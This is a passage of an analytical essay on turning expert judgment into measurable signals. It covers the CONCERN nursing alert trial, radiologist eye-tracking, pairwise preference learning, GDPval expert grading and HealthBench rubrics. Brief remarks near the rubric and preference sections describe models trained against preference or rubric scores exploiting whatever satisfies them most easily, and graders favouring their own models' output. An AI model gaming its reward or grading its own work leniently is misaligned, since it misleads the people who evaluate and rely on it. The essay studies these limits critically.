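Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year at each of two American health systems and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use the system and 37 to continue as usual. They counted 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 265 among 27,869 without it, which NEJM Journal Watch reports as rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the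 risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Stays were also shorter. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti credits the system with "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team."

This is unusually strong evidence for a method of this kind, because it comes from a large randomized trial and concerns deaths rather than ratings. But the 2024 preprint counts a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and then died there, the death apparently wasn't counted. Such transfers were 24.9% more likely with CONCERN, so some deaths may have gone uncounted. The extra transfers could equally have saved lives by getting patients to intensive care in time.

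The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgment, because the other units had no comparable new alert. Warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results, according to NEJM Journal Watch. However, NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced another system, the Epic Deterioration Index. That study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. A trial comparing the two systems directly would better show what the nurses' patterns add.

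Hospitals could also ask nurses whether they are worried. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* reports that a Dutch score built from indicators of nurses' worry has improved identification of at-risk patients. A nurse who fills in such a score gives her colleagues some idea of what is wrong. CONCERN's red icon mainly shows them that somebody should look, though they can open a screen with details of the prediction. CONCERN's advantage is that it requires no extra time from the nurse and can pick up a concern she wouldn't have reported.

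That advantage depends on nurses continuing to record things as they did before. If a hospital required the same notes on every patient every hour, worried and unworried nurses would leave similar records. Nurses who learned that extra comments turn the icon red might also start writing comments just to change it. CONCERN can't replace nurses, because without them there would be no pattern to analyze.

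### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking records attention in more detail. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for small lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked close to the nodule. In another 25% they looked too briefly to recognize it, and in the remaining 45% they looked at it for a long time but still didn't report it. The study was small, so the percentages are rough. A written report would have left out the nodule in all these cases, but the recordings showed that it had often held the radiologist's attention.

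A neural network could learn from where a radiologist looks. The label "pneumonia" doesn't show which part of an X-ray mattered, but a record of the radiologist's gaze narrows it down. In 2021 Alexandros Karargyris and colleagues published recordings of a radiologist's eye movements while reading 1,083 chest X-rays, along with the dictated reports, so that developers could train networks on both. One radiologist's habits may not be typical, and a thousand images is very few for machine learning.

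Gaze also shows only where an expert looked, not why. A radiologist may look at the edge of the heart because it is abnormal, to check that it is normal, or because her training taught her to look there next. A map of her gaze would be easy to inspect, but it would miss much of what radiologists perceive in a half-second glimpse of a mammogram, which allows only one or two eye movements and doesn't let them locate the abnormality.

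### Choosing the better of two results

Experts can often recognize good work without being able to define it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to give each clip a score $r$, assuming that

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

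If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the person is expected to prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network's scores until they fit the person's choices, and the robot then practices whatever earns a high score. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach it a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier one.

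People can train a network to judge backflips by repeatedly choosing the better of two clips, without stating what makes a backflip look right. But each choice conveys at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether both clips were good or both were terrible. The network also learns any bias that affects the choices. If experts tend to pick the longer of two reports because it looks more thorough, the network will reward length.

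Comparisons of professional work take much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of people in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared results by AI models and by humans without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main results used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, which is roughly a working year for one person.

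These experts also wrote detailed justifications for their choices, which OpenAI used to work out why models lost. Most often the models had failed to follow instructions, though GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Such reasons are useful for improving a model, but they have the weaknesses of any explanation that someone gives after choosing.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of experts 1 if they agreed, 0 if they preferred opposite results, and one half if only one called a tie. The average was 71%. Coin tosses with no ties would have averaged 50%, so an individual expert's verdict is informative but far from decisive. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models often favor their own output and is another reason for caution about GPT-4o's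 ratings of its own tutoring.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a different grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and found that it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 60% or 80%, and the paper treated ties differently, so the result doesn't establish that the grader is as good as another expert.

We can't use GDPval to measure how well comparisons capture the deepest expertise, because OpenAI left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge. It also left out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people. An expert comparing two finished reports can notice only flaws visible in the reports.

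### Scoring by written criteria

Experts can instead write down what a good result should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, does this for medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion consists of a statement, a positive or negative number of points, and a verdict on whether the answer met it. If a question's criteria offer 10 points in total, an answer that earns 7 but loses 5 for a dangerous omission scores 20%.

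The main advantage of written criteria over a bare preference is that anyone can see why an answer scored badly. Doctors can also correct a criterion they think is wrong. But someone still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion, and doctors often disagree about that.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether an answer met a written criterion. Usually two doctors judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Doctors ruled that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two doctors giving verdicts at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. Writing the criteria down therefore left a lot to individual judgment.

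Differences in how readily doctors gave a pass accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat most of the other 81.8% as disagreement over particular cases. Some of it must also reflect differences between the answers, since some met a criterion and others didn't. The disagreement rate implies that roughly 60% of all the variation came from doctors giving different verdicts on the same answer.

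Doctors disagreed most often about whether an answer had asked for enough background (30%) and least often about whether it had expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19%). The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written cases should reduce disagreement a little, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. None of the text properties the researchers tried predicted well where doctors would disagree.

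Experts agree to a similar extent under the two approaches. HealthBench's doctors achieved a bit more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance, and GDPval's experts achieved at most about two-fifths. The tasks are too different to say which method is more reliable, but these figures don't support the idea that written criteria bring expert judgment close to measurement.

Deciding how many points each criterion is worth takes another unstated judgment. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. Its own method derives criteria automatically from medical guidelines, so a reader can trace each one to published evidence. This solves the problem where a guideline exists, but it excludes anything good doctors know that the guidelines omit.

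A list can also miss how the parts of an answer work together. Suppose an answer about chest pain earns points for advising the reader to call an ambulance, asking how long the pain has lasted and mentioning other possible causes. It could earn all of these points and still not mention the ambulance until the ninth paragraph. A doctor who read the whole answer would object at once, but the answer loses points for the delay only if the list's author anticipated it.

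The omission matters more when developers use criteria to train a model, because training then favors whatever way of satisfying the list is easiest. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues published Rubrics as Rewards, a method in which a language model checks an answer against a list written for that question and the result becomes the reward. They reported better results on HealthBench than when the grader gave only one overall rating. This supports using criteria, but HealthBench also scores answers by criteria, so it may not detect what such training neglects.

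### Separate scores first, intuition last

The structured interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army combines separate criteria with an overall judgment. The army had asked him to improve its interviews of combat recruits, in which interviewers talked to each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes to form a general impression. These impressions predicted almost nothing. Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression would not raise every score.

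The interviewers hated this, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier, and giving one more score from 1 to 5. A few months later he compared the scores with commanding officers' evaluations of several hundred recruits. The sum of the six trait scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the final formula.

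Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the final score added anything, because interviewers might simply have been repeating the six scores they had just given. If two scores each correlate $v$ with performance and $\rho$ with each other, their average correlates

$$v\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.30. If the closed-eyes score is nearly a copy of the sum, with $\rho = 0.95$, averaging the two scores raises the correlation only to 0.304. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it rises to 0.346. The army could have used the correlation between its two scores to learn how much intuition contributed, but Kahneman's account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) doesn't include that figure.

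Later research on hiring supports the structured part of Kahneman's method. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with job performance on average and unstructured ones 0.19, which means they account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. Most of the structured interviews covered don't end with an intuitive score, so the estimates don't test that last step of Kahneman's method.

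In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the idea to large business decisions and called it the mediating assessments protocol. A company considering a takeover would first list the few questions that matter most, such as how well the two firms' products fit together. People would then assess each question separately, on the facts, and as independently of one another as possible. The directors would wait until they had all the assessments before discussing the decision as a whole, and could then use their intuition. The case for the protocol rests largely on the research into interviews, because companies make too few takeovers to compare one procedure with another.

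In the experiment with skin conditions, reading a list first made experienced doctors less accurate, so this order may not suit every kind of judgment. The old impressions of Kahneman's interviewers were nearly useless, so they had little intuition to protect, and structure gave them better material to work with. A dermatologist may already see the right things, and a list can distract her from them. Another difference is that the interviewers gathered their own facts, while the doctors read lists written by someone else. A hospital could keep the list from influencing the first impression by having one doctor judge the picture at a glance and another work through the list, neither knowing the other's answer.

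### The cost in steps to inspect

Methods that require less explanation from experts can capture more of their unexplained judgment, but they leave less for anyone else to check. A preference between two reports can reflect everything the expert noticed, but, like a chess network's move, it comes with no reasoning steps. Anyone can inspect HealthBench's criteria, but the criteria leave out whatever the people who wrote them couldn't specify or didn't think of.

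GPT-4o's tutoring guidance was easy to read and did better than the experts' framework, but its eight steps don't explain how GPT-4o chose the hint for each child. A reviewer could approve every line of the guidance without knowing why a particular reply was good or bad, so the guidance is less of an exception than it seems.

When people can't inspect the steps behind a judgment, they can sometimes check the results. A hospital can check how often patients with a red icon deteriorate. An army that records trait scores before the intuitive score can find the recruits for whom the two scores differ and see which was right. The hospital and the army both have hundreds of similar cases and learn fairly soon how each turned out. A fire department has far fewer orders to leave a burning house, and when the floor doesn't collapse, the department may never learn whether the order was a mistake or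 the fire just went out in time.
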